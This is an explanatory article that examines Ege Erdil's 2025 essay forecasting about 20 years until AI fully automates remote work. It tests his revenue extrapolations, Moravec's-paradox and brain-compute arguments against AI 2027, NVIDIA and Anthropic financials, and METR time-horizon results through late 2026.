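# Ege Erdil's "The case for multi-decade AI timelines"

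## What the essay forecasts and the view it opposes

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* is an essay by Ege Erdil on how long it will take AI to become able to do all the work that people can do from a computer at home. It came out on 26 April 2025 in Gradient Updates, the weekly newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Erdil's central estimate is about 20 years. People in the field call such forecasts "timelines", and many of them held much shorter ones, of ten years at most and in some cases two or three.

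Erdil had worked on AI forecasting at Epoch AI, and by the time the essay appeared he was starting a company, Mechanize, with his Epoch colleague Tamay Besiroglu. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed the two that April and had invested in Mechanize, described it as a startup dedicated to fully automating work. Erdil and Besiroglu expected AI to take over most of the economy and explosive economic growth to follow, so Erdil's long timelines do not come from doubt that AI can do this. In August 2026 Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, relayed a Business Insider report that Google was in talks over a deal with Mechanize, which by then trained AI agents to write software. When Erdil returned to the podcast on 27 November 2026, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduced him as a researcher at Google DeepMind.

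### The milestone and the probabilities

A usable AI forecast needs a milestone that an observer could check and a probability of reaching it by a given date. Without these, two people can predict "human-level AI" in the same year but have different events in mind, or agree on the event but differ widely in how sure they are. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, mostly avoids the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) when writing about timelines because experts use it in such different ways.

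Erdil's milestone is the full automation of remote work, meaning that AI can do every job task a person can do from a computer at home. This includes accounting, programming, running a team by video call and a good deal of scientific research, but not plumbing or most nursing.

The forecast depends heavily on the word "every". When Patel asked when a "drop-in remote worker" would arrive, Besiroglu objected that the answer depended on whether the system had to do most remote tasks or all of them. Erdil was answering for "literally everything". In the same conversation, he expected AI to be able to book a flight by the end of 2025 but thought this would change little, since travel agents spend little of their working time booking flights. Under this definition, the forecast could still be right if AI took over large parts of many office jobs years before the milestone.

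Erdil's median timeline is about 20 years, meaning he thinks the milestone is as likely as not to arrive by roughly 2045. He also gives it around a 30% chance of arriving within 10 years, which leaves about 20% for the decade from 2035 to 2045 and 50% for the years after that. A constant chance of about 3.4% a year would produce similar figures, 29% after ten years and 50% after twenty. "Multi-decade" therefore describes the middle of a wide range of dates, with nearly a third of the probability in the first decade. Erdil calls ten years plausible because a simple extrapolation of AI revenue, with no slowdown, points to about 2035.

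Erdil places his 20-year forecast between the views of Dario Amodei and William Nordhaus. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thought that only two or three years might remain until AI surpassed "almost all humans at almost everything". Nordhaus, an economist, still believed that more than 100 years might remain. Neither was forecasting remote work in particular, so the comparison with Erdil's figure is loose. Erdil writes that most people in the world would find his view quite aggressive, while most people in AI, including many at Epoch AI, would find it slow. He particularly objects that people treated timelines of one to ten years as the default, which put the burden of proof on anyone who disagreed.

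### A different forecast from the month before

On 28 March 2025 Epoch AI released a podcast episode, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, in which Erdil debated Matthew Barnett, a colleague with some of the shortest timelines in the group. They first discussed when economic output in the United States, or perhaps the world, would grow by more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years, or around 2060, while Barnett's was 10 to 15 years.

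Economic growth is a different milestone from the one the essay forecasts. Firms have to buy AI systems and put them to use before output rises, and much of the economy is physical work. Barnett considered a more extreme threshold, growth of 30% a year, and was only 70 to 80% sure that growth would reach it even if a system matched humans at everything and was cheap to run. A growth forecast therefore involves uncertainty about AI's economic effects as well as its capabilities.

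In the same episode, Erdil said "maybe 30 years" for AI that could do any job that could in principle be done remotely. That milestone is very close to the essay's, but his figure differs from the essay's.

| Date and occasion | Milestone | Erdil's median |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, written dialogue | AI can do any job that could be done remotely | about 40 years (around 2063) |
| March 2025, podcast | AI can do any job that could be done remotely | about 30 years (around 2055) |
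| March 2025, podcast | Growth above 5% a year for a couple of years | about 35 years (around 2060) |
| April 2025, interview | AI can do literally everything that can be done remotely | around 2045 |
| 26 April 2025, essay | Full automation of remote work | about 20 years (around 2045) |

Erdil does not explain in the essay why his estimate fell from 30 years to 20. He guessed 30 years on the podcast but supports the essay's figure with a calculation, so 20 years is more likely to reflect his considered view. The exact number is still uncertain, but in the spring of 2025 his median for this milestone was between two and three decades away.

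Barnett questioned Erdil about the direction of these changes, arguing that a forecaster whose every revision shortens the forecast can predict the next revision and should make it now. Erdil replied that he had not revised often enough to suggest a bias. He said the largest change had come long before, when he first studied AI. Until then, he might have said that growth of 30% a year was 200 years away. He attributed the later move from 40 to 30 years mainly to AI companies' revenue, which had grown faster than he expected. Barnett's objection became somewhat stronger a month later, when the essay shortened the forecast again.

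### *AI 2027*

Erdil's example of short timelines is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which appeared earlier in the same month as his essay. *AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that focuses its AI systems first on AI research. By early 2026, AI help lets the company improve its algorithms 50% faster than it otherwise would. In January 2027 a newer system triples the pace. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, outlined the sequence to a reporter for The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025): AI becomes a superhuman coder in early 2027, a superhuman AI researcher by mid-2027, a superintelligent AI researcher in late 2027 or early 2028, and then a general superintelligence. Automating other remote work is hardly a goal in this scenario. AI becomes able to do that work because automated research has already produced systems that surpass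 people at everything.

In a note added in November 2025, the scenario's authors explain that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can be later than the mode because delays can run to decades, while the event cannot come earlier than now. The post that launched the scenario, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records two of the authors' median forecasts for AGI as of April 2025: 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland, whose median for the superhuman coder was 2030. Kokotajlo's AGI median had been 2027 in January 2024, when the group began its first draft, and Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to that earlier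 median.

Erdil's median was about 17 years later than Kokotajlo's and 14 years later than Lifland's. Kokotajlo and Lifland were forecasting a slightly different milestone, AGI, which they defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all mental work. A written dialogue on timelines from November 2023 allows a closer comparison between Erdil and Kokotajlo. In it, Kokotajlo gave a median of 2027, four years away, for AI that could do 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Erdil gave 40 years, ten times as long, for AI that could do any job that could be remote.

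### How much the gap matters

One critic with shorter timelines, replying to the essay in an online comment, thought Erdil's view was not far from their own. The critic gave full automation of remote work within ten years a 65 to 70% chance, compared with Erdil's 30%. The critic suggested that the more important difference might be over the next three years, putting the chance of AGI in that period at 25 to 30% and guessing that Erdil's figure was very low. The critic's probability was somewhat concentrated in those years because they expected growth in computing power and research effort to slow around 2029 if nobody had built AGI by then.

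The critic's guess looks right, although the essay gives no three-year figure. A constant yearly chance that fits Erdil's other numbers would give about 10% over three years. His reasoning suggests a lower figure, because it makes full automation depend on far more computing power than anyone could install by 2028.

Even so, the critic held that a 30% chance and a 65% chance within a decade justify quite similar actions. This is reasonable for precautions that have to be ready early, because a government that believed Erdil's figure would already have reason to prepare. The critic thought it more useful to make progress on two other disagreements. One is about takeoff, the passage from AI that roughly matches people to AI far beyond them. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in its systems has little time to correct it if takeoff lasts months, but can make repeated attempts if takeoff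 lasts many years. The other is about how hard it will be to align AI systems, which means getting them to pursue the aims that people intend.

Another commenter answered that a median of 5 years and a median of 20 call for different plans. Over 20 years, politics has far more chance to affect whether anyone builds AGI at all, so questions such as how stable the American economy will be become worth asking. Some alignment research also has to be done in sequence, because each result depends on the one before, and extra staff cannot speed it up much. The commenter's examples were mathematical research on how an agent should reason and on which concepts different minds will share, along with efforts to raise human intelligence. A project that needs ten years has a 70% chance of finishing before full automation on Erdil's numbers, and a 30 to 35% chance on the critic's.

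The same commenter noted that Erdil's essay also argues about takeoff. This makes it hard to follow the critic's proposal to discuss takeoff separately from timelines. The early dates in *AI 2027* depend on AI research speeding itself up, and Erdil's later date depends partly on his doubt that it will.

Erdil gives three arguments. First, he considers AI revenue the most reliable trend to extrapolate. If it kept growing at its recent rate, it would match the world's wages for remote work in about eight years, and he expects growth to slow. Second, he argues that AI systems will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers they replace. He bases this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for humans, such as moving and perceiving, are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Third, he thinks a software-only singularity is unlikely. This is a feedback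 loop in which AI improves AI software faster and faster while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. He doubts it will happen because research also requires computing power for experiments and data from the real world.

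## The argument from revenue trends

Erdil questions an argument people with short timelines often make, that AI has improved so much in five years that little can remain before it does all remote work. He asks which trend this argument extrapolates. No benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work. The trend in labour's share of the US economy is at least relevant, but extending it would put automation a century or more away. Most people seem to be extrapolating their sense of how intelligent or impressive AI has become, and nobody knows how impressive a system has to be to do every remote job.

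Erdil prefers revenue, particularly that of NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips. NVIDIA is a public company that reports results every quarter, and it sells to large technology companies and other data-center owners as well as to AI developers. One online commenter called its revenue a bad proxy because chip purchases measure AI's inputs rather than its outputs. The complaint is fair, since firms can buy chips for years in the hope of profits that never arrive. But as of April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish quarterly accounts, and better data was hard to find.

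### The $20 trillion threshold

To get a date from chip revenue, Erdil needs a level of revenue that would correspond to full automation, and he uses the total wages people earn for remote work. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. Erdil puts the result at $7.4 trillion a year, which implies a GDP of about $27 trillion. US GDP in 2024 was closer to $29 trillion, which would give about $8 trillion and barely change the forecast.

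The US economy is about a quarter of the world's, so Erdil multiplies the US figure by four and gets roughly $30 trillion. He then cuts this to $20 trillion because remote jobs make up a smaller share of wages in most other countries. The size of the cut is a judgement, but it matters little as long as revenue doubles every year, because a threshold of $30 trillion would delay the date by only seven months.

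### Three ways to extend the line

NVIDIA (2025) reported revenue of $39.3 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, or about $157 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow 127-fold, or almost exactly seven doublings, to reach $20 trillion a year.

Erdil's exponential extrapolation, which assumes no slowdown, takes seven to eight years. NVIDIA's accounts support this range. Revenue in that quarter was 78% higher than a year before, and at that rate the extrapolation would take 8.4 years. Revenue for the full fiscal year grew 114%, and at that rate it would take 6.4 years.

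Erdil says that since early 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, NVIDIA's annualized revenue had risen by about $20 billion every quarter. If that linear growth continued, revenue would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. The true increase was slightly smaller. Quarterly revenue rose from the $22.1 billion that NVIDIA reported for January 2024 to $39.3 billion a year later, or about $17 billion of extra annualized revenue per quarter. Erdil thinks a timeline of centuries is clearly too pessimistic, but he takes the linear trend as evidence that percentage growth was already falling, as it must when a company adds the same amount to a larger total each quarter.

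Erdil's preferred forecast lies between linear and exponential revenue growth. Each time revenue doubles, the growth rate halves under linear growth and stays the same under exponential growth. In his forecast, it falls by about 30% per doubling.

Erdil's precedent is the dotcom boom. The worldwide revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000. It is still below $10 trillion, and Erdil counts at most two further doublings since 2000 after inflation, compared with ten in the decade before. Growth to his $10 trillion ceiling would be about 2.7 doublings after inflation, because US prices have not quite doubled since 2000, but even that would mean growth slowed roughly tenfold.

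### How much slowdown it takes to reach decades

Erdil writes that the exact figure of 30% affects the date but not the conclusion, because any allowance for a slowdown would give multi-decade timelines. A short calculation, which is not in the essay, shows this is wrong. Suppose the first doubling from $157 billion takes one year, and the growth rate keeps a fraction *f* of its value at each doubling. The second doubling then takes 1/*f* years, the third takes 1/*f*², and seven doublings take the sum of 1/*f*ⁿ for n from 0 to 6.

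| Fall in growth rate per doubling | *f* | Years to $20 trillion | Years spent on the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 15 | 3.8 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 26 | 8.5 |
| 50% (linear growth) | 0.5 | 127 | 64 |

A slowdown of 10% per doubling adds only three years to the exponential forecast. Reaching Erdil's median of 20 years takes a slowdown of about 25%. The multi-decade conclusion therefore depends on how sharp the slowdown is, and the essay's only evidence on that is NVIDIA's recent results and the dotcom boom.

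The dotcom boom does not support a gradual decline of 30% per doubling. Internet revenue kept doubling for ten years and then almost stopped, so a forecaster in 1999 would have seen little sign of this in the revenue figures. A similar break could stop AI revenue well short of $20 trillion, or come too late to matter. Another online commenter suggested that a break could come because chip factories have been switching production from other customers to AI, and this source of growth runs out when there is little left to switch. The commenter expected the trend to end between 2027 and 2033.

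### Whether chip revenue has to match the wage bill

The threshold is based on the assumption that AI able to do all remote work would bring NVIDIA as much money as the workers now earn. But AI might be far cheaper. If it did the same work for a tenth of the wages, customers would pay $2 trillion a year, unless the low price led them to buy much more work. Even with a 30% slowdown per doubling, NVIDIA would reach $2 trillion in about six and a half years. Erdil expects the first AI workers to cost about as much to run as people do, so the threshold depends partly on his separate argument about computing power. There he assumes spending of $10 trillion a year on data-center computing, a figure he calls generous. Using it as the threshold would shorten the 26 years to 17 or 18.

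Anthropic has already cut some prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, although higher usage more than made up for it.

Chips are also only part of what AI customers pay for. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026) that computing costs AI developers $10 million to $15 million per megawatt of data-center capacity, while Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. At that ratio, AI revenue of $20 trillion would correspond to $4 trillion to $6 trillion of spending on computing, and NVIDIA would receive only some of it. In early 2025, by contrast, Erdil put the AI industry's annual revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars, less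 than the roughly $100 billion that customers had spent on NVIDIA chips in 2024. Because the ratio of AI revenue to computing spending is so unstable, chip revenue is a poor measure of how much work AI is doing.

Revenue may also lag behind capability, because firms need time to put AI to use. These corrections all bring the date forward, but wage growth pushes it back. If the world's wage bill rises by 4% a year, it will double in about 18 years. This hardly affects a seven-year forecast, but it adds another doubling of revenue, and a slow one, to a forecast of 20 years or more.

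### NVIDIA's results since the essay

NVIDIA has since reported seven more quarters of results. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, or $463 billion annualized. The table compares its annualized revenue, in billions of dollars, with the three extrapolations, all starting from January 2025. The slowdown column assumes, as before, that the first doubling takes a year.

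| Quarter ended | Actual | Exponential (7 to 8 years) | 30% slowdown per doubling | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 157 | 157 | 157 | 157 |
| October 2025 | 228 | 248–264 | 264 | 217 |
| January 2026 | 272 | 288–314 | 314 | 237 |
| July 2026 | 385 | 390–445 | 401 | 277 |
| October 2026 | 463 | 454–529 | 452 | 297 |

The linear trend fit well for most of 2025 and then failed badly. Revenue is now near the bottom of the exponential range, but it is also close to the slowdown path, because this kind of slowdown has little effect until after the first doubling. The growth rate is more informative. On the slowdown path, revenue would have grown about 71% in the year to October 2026. It grew 103%, up from the 73% NVIDIA reported for the January quarter. Erdil expected the growth rate to fall as revenue rose, but it increased over these seven quarters.

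This shortens his forecast even if the slowdown begins now. NVIDIA needs 5.4 more doublings to reach $20 trillion. If the next one takes a year and the growth rate then falls by 30% with each doubling, NVIDIA gets there in 14 years, around 2040 instead of 2051. With no slowdown, the date is still early 2032.

NVIDIA's forecast points to slower growth in the next quarter. The company expects revenue of $130 billion, but that quarter has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Over a normal 13 weeks the figure would be about $121 billion, 4% above the October quarter, whereas doubling every year requires 19% growth a quarter. But the forecast leaves out sales of data-center computing products to China, and companies tend to set such forecasts low.

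A more serious doubt is whether all of the demand is genuine. NVIDIA has helped AI startups borrow money, which they then spend on its chips. Kathryn Harrigan of Columbia Business School says this makes it harder to judge what demand would be without the support (Estrada, 2026, *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe puts CFO Colette*). The US Securities and Exchange Commission is reportedly investigating the company's accounting but has not announced any finding of wrongdoing. By 20 November NVIDIA's shares had lost 40% in a month, which Tangermann (2026) described as their longest losing streak since 2008 (*The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*). Investors may be anticipating a dotcom-style break, but none has yet appeared in reported revenue.

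### AI companies' revenue and capital spending

AI developers' sales have grown much faster than NVIDIA's. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year before. OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. At that rate, the two companies together were earning about $108 billion a year, several times what Erdil had estimated for the whole industry 18 months earlier.

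Revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI has shown signs of slowing. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, a far steeper decline than Erdil's 30% per doubling, though it comes from a single pair of quarters. Sales then picked up in October, when the company's "run rate" rose by about 14% in one month to $81 billion. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, explains that Anthropic calculates this figure by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding twelve months of subscriptions, so one strong month can inflate it. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth in the run rate will slow, possibly sharply. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50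 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections.

Capital spending gives a clearer reason to expect slower growth in chip sales. In the August interview, Dylan Patel put AI capital spending at a little over $1 trillion in 2026 and more than $2 trillion in 2028, which is one doubling in two years. NVIDIA's annualized revenue is already nearly half of the 2026 total, and if it kept doubling every year, it would reach about $1.85 trillion by October 2028. That would leave little for buildings, power and other companies' chips unless spending went far above $2 trillion. If Dylan Patel is right about 2028, the exponential trend will probably end within two years.

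### A revenue forecast with much earlier dates

In August 2026 the group behind *AI 2027* began to use revenue in its forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, defined as AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. One of its three methods uses revenue. The other two extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers and how long a coding task AI can complete. The authors rely most on the speedup method because they are more confident about how large a speedup would correspond to an Automated Coder.

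The revenue method uses the leading AI developer's revenue and leaves out NVIDIA's. It also links revenue to capability, whereas Erdil links it to time. AI Futures Project measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many benchmarks, and finds that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point increase in the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. AI Futures Project then guesses the leading company's revenue when it first builds an Automated Coder, and its model estimates when AI will be capable enough to earn that much. Slower data-center construction delays the date, and AI that speeds up AI research brings it forward.

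They acknowledge that the method leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as higher profit margins or a larger share of computing power going to customers. To allow for these, and because they expect growth to slow soon, they assume that revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year for several years. All three methods gave similar dates, and their overall medians for an Automated Coder run from November 2027 to January 2030. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs to each method and say they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

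Part of the gap with Erdil's forecast comes from using a different milestone. An Automated Coder has to do only one kind of remote work at one company, so the corresponding revenue can be far below $20 trillion. The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of revenue series. A threshold ten times higher delays it by only 14 to 17 months if revenue grows five- to sevenfold a year, but by more than three years on NVIDIA's exponential trend.

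If Anthropic's revenue kept growing that fast from its third-quarter level, it would pass Erdil's $20 trillion in three to three and a half years. At $50 million of revenue per megawatt, Anthropic would then need about 400 gigawatts of data centers, not far below the average electricity use of the United States. Nobody could build that much by 2030, so either growth will slow well before then or Anthropic will have to earn far more from each unit of computing power than it does now.

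## The argument from Moravec's paradox and computing power

Erdil's second argument is about how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. He expects the first AI systems that can do whole jobs to be no better than the human brain at turning computing power into economic value, and not much faster than people at most of the work. Many people with short timelines assume instead that once AI can do a task, it will soon do it far faster and more cheaply than a person. Erdil thinks they get this impression from narrow writing, coding and reasoning tasks.

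### Why ordinary skills are hard for machines

Moravec's paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1980s that computers could do well at board games and intelligence tests but lacked a small child's ability to see and move. The usual explanation is that natural selection has improved how animals perceive, move and handle objects over hundreds of millions of years, so the brain does these things very efficiently and is hard to match. Arithmetic and formal logic are so recent that selection has had almost no time to act on them, which is why people are slow at both and machines overtook them easily.

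On the Epoch podcast with Barnett, Erdil argued that if people differ little in their ability at a task, evolution has probably optimized them heavily for it, and it will be difficult for machines. Chess ability, by contrast, varies widely. Computers needed a combined hardware and software improvement of about 100,000 times to get from the level of a club player to that of a world champion, although the two players' brains are about the same size. Barnett contrasted chess with assembling IKEA furniture, which nearly everyone can do. Employers and examiners test for abilities that vary, so people tend to be impressed by AI that is good at mathematics and to overlook the common abilities that most jobs depend on.

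Erdil accepted that this rule has counterexamples. Conversation is one, since nearly every adult is fluent in a language, yet AI could hold a conversation well before it could reliably navigate a website. This is probably because the internet contains an enormous amount of text but very few records of people carrying out tasks step by step. The supply of training data may therefore matter as much as evolutionary history.

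Erdil applies the paradox to speed and cost. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at the work of OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. He expects AI's advantage to keep shrinking as it takes on tasks the brain does well. One reason is that, by 2025, reasoning models were already writing out long intermediate steps before answering, and agents were doing so before each action, which uses far more computing power.

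Three examples are weak evidence for a trend, and speed also depends on what customers will pay. For example, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic offers its Claude Fable 5.2 model at 2.5 times the normal speed for twice the price.

### Agency and common sense in early 2025

Erdil made a fuller case on the podcast. He thought AI most lacked agency, meaning the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it when circumstances change. In five years, AI had gone from worse than almost any human programmer to among the best in the world at competitive programming, but its agency had improved much more slowly. Anthropic's Claude had recently needed about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game, even though it had seen many walkthroughs and could have told a stuck player what to do. When something unexpected happened, models often concluded that the game was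 broken.

He also described two puzzles by Colin Fraser, who writes about the limitations of language models. In the first, only one of 16 files contains a password, each command costs $1, and the model is told that if a file is empty, all lower-numbered files are empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, but even reasoning models opened files at random. In the second, a password in one of ten files is worth $3 and each look costs $1. A search takes about five looks on average, so the best choice is not to play, but models usually played. Because both puzzles are short, Erdil considered poor agency a separate problem from losing track of long tasks.

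Barnett agreed with most of these criticisms but expected developers to fix the problems sooner. AI had mastered games such as Go in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematical reasoning in the mid-2020s. He argued that if only a few such areas were left, AI might master them all within 10 to 15 years. Erdil replied that those advances had required about a billionfold increase in computing power, and that he expected only about another thousandfold by 2030. He thought this might be enough for AI to master one more area, probably not agency.

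The two also disagreed about how far skills learned on one kind of task carry over to others. Barnett suggested recording people at work and then using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and its developers reward success. Erdil thought this was probably the most promising approach. He gave a better than 80% chance that a trillion tokens (word fragments) of data on models carrying out plans would be enough to solve the problem, but nobody had that data or knew what it would cost. His forecast therefore depends heavily on whether developers can produce such data cheaply.

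Erdil said he would change his mind if he saw rapid improvement on an agency benchmark he trusted, or if models became competent at video games they had no walkthrough for. Either would sway him more than further revenue growth would.

### Longer tasks since then

Nine days before the podcast episode, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which reports a relevant trend in AI models' "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that it completes half the time. The paper describes agents that had most of the skills for individual steps but struggled to string them together, and could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant.

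Horizons have since grown very quickly. In January 2026 the longest was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected it to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR had few very long tasks, so the estimate for Opus 4.6 was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

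METR updated its tests on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

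The results were much worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that this faster progress might not extend to work that is harder to check.

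The trend in horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

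Horizons also look much shorter in everyday use. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

Erdil's former colleagues at Epoch AI have tested AI on their own jobs, which are close to the remote work he was forecasting. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The two best models met an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch's standard for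 an employee.

One explanation is that models still do not learn on the job as people do. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says this limits their productivity, even though he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Erdil was right that strong results in mathematics and programming would not quickly produce a competent employee. But his claim that agency was not improving rapidly no longer holds for long tasks with checkable results.

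### How many brains the chips amount to

Erdil supports his 20-year estimate by calculating how much inference compute (the computing power used to run trained models) AI workers will need. He expects that at first they will need at least the equivalent of one human brain for each person they replace, because models need more examples than people to learn the same thing and their cost advantage is shrinking.

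The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number done each second. Erdil puts a human brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is about the speed of one NVIDIA H100 chip. The calculation then goes as follows:

- If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 20 years.
- Spending of $10 trillion a year would buy 3 × 10³³ FLOP, or about 10²⁶ FLOP/s running all year.
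- Eight billion brains amount to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, so AI would have about 12 times as much computing power as humanity.

At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-center chips together had about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, equal to 4 million brains. The forecast therefore implies a 25,000-fold increase. Spending would have to rise a hundredfold from the roughly $100 billion of 2024, and the price of computing would have to fall about 250-fold, halving every two and a half years.

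The argument has a gap because Erdil starts with the people who do remote work but sets the threshold at all the brains in the world, including those of children, pensioners and farmers. He describes this as a natural point for AI work to overtake human work in economic importance, but that is a different event from the automation of remote work. The table, which is not Erdil's calculation, shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Its figure of 500 million remote workers is only illustrative, and its dates assume steady growth to 10²⁶ FLOP/s over 20 years, a doubling about every 16 months.

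| Threshold | FLOP/s | Multiple of late-2024 stock | Doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million remote workers | 5 × 10²³ | 125 | 7 | about 2034 |
| All 8 billion people | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2,000 | 11 | about 2040 |
| Erdil's 20-year projection | 10²⁶ | 25,000 | 14.6 | about 2045 |

On Erdil's assumptions, computing power would match the brains of all remote workers about nine years after the essay, and all human brains about five years before his median. The surplus in 2045 allows for AI that uses computing power less efficiently than the brain does, but Erdil says it is unclear whether AI will be less efficient or more. The dates could be earlier because a chip can run for nearly 8,800 hours a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. They could also be later, because companies use many of their chips for training and research, and chips rarely reach their rated speed.

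The brain estimate is even less certain. Researchers can roughly estimate how many connections there are between brain cells and how often they carry signals, but nobody knows how many arithmetic operations are equivalent to one signal. A tenfold error in either direction would move the dates in the table by about four and a half years.

The stock of chips has grown faster than the rate used in the table. NVIDIA reported roughly $500 billion of revenue between the end of January 2025 and October 2026, five times what customers spent on its chips in 2024. This suggests that the stock has grown about fivefold, to the equivalent of some 20 million H100s, doubling every nine or ten months. The estimate is rough, because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar and some of the revenue came from other products. At that pace, the stock would pass the remote-worker threshold around 2030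 and the threshold for all brains around 2033. If it doubled every 16 months from now on, the dates would be about 2033 and 2038. The slower pace is more likely if growth in capital spending slows.

Erdil acknowledged on the podcast that having enough chips does not mean that anyone will know how to write the software. Until about 2022, he said, one could argue that AI lagged behind the brain because developers had not used enough computing power. By 2025 a single chip could match his estimate of the brain's computing power, and the largest training runs had passed his estimate of what a brain uses while learning, about 10²⁴ FLOP. The remaining gap therefore had to come from worse software. Erdil gave about a 15% chance that AI would match the brain by 2030.

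### Revenue and cost per chip

Erdil checks his claim against revenue. In early 2025 the world's data centers had a few million H100 equivalents, a unit that measures chips' computing power relative to an H100. The AI industry's annual revenue was about $10,000 per H100 equivalent, close to the world's economic output per person. On Erdil's estimate, then, chips with the computing power of a human brain earned about as much as an average person produced. Revenue per H100 equivalent had stayed fairly constant since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, although models had improved enormously. Erdil wrote that he would not be surprised if it fell by 2030.

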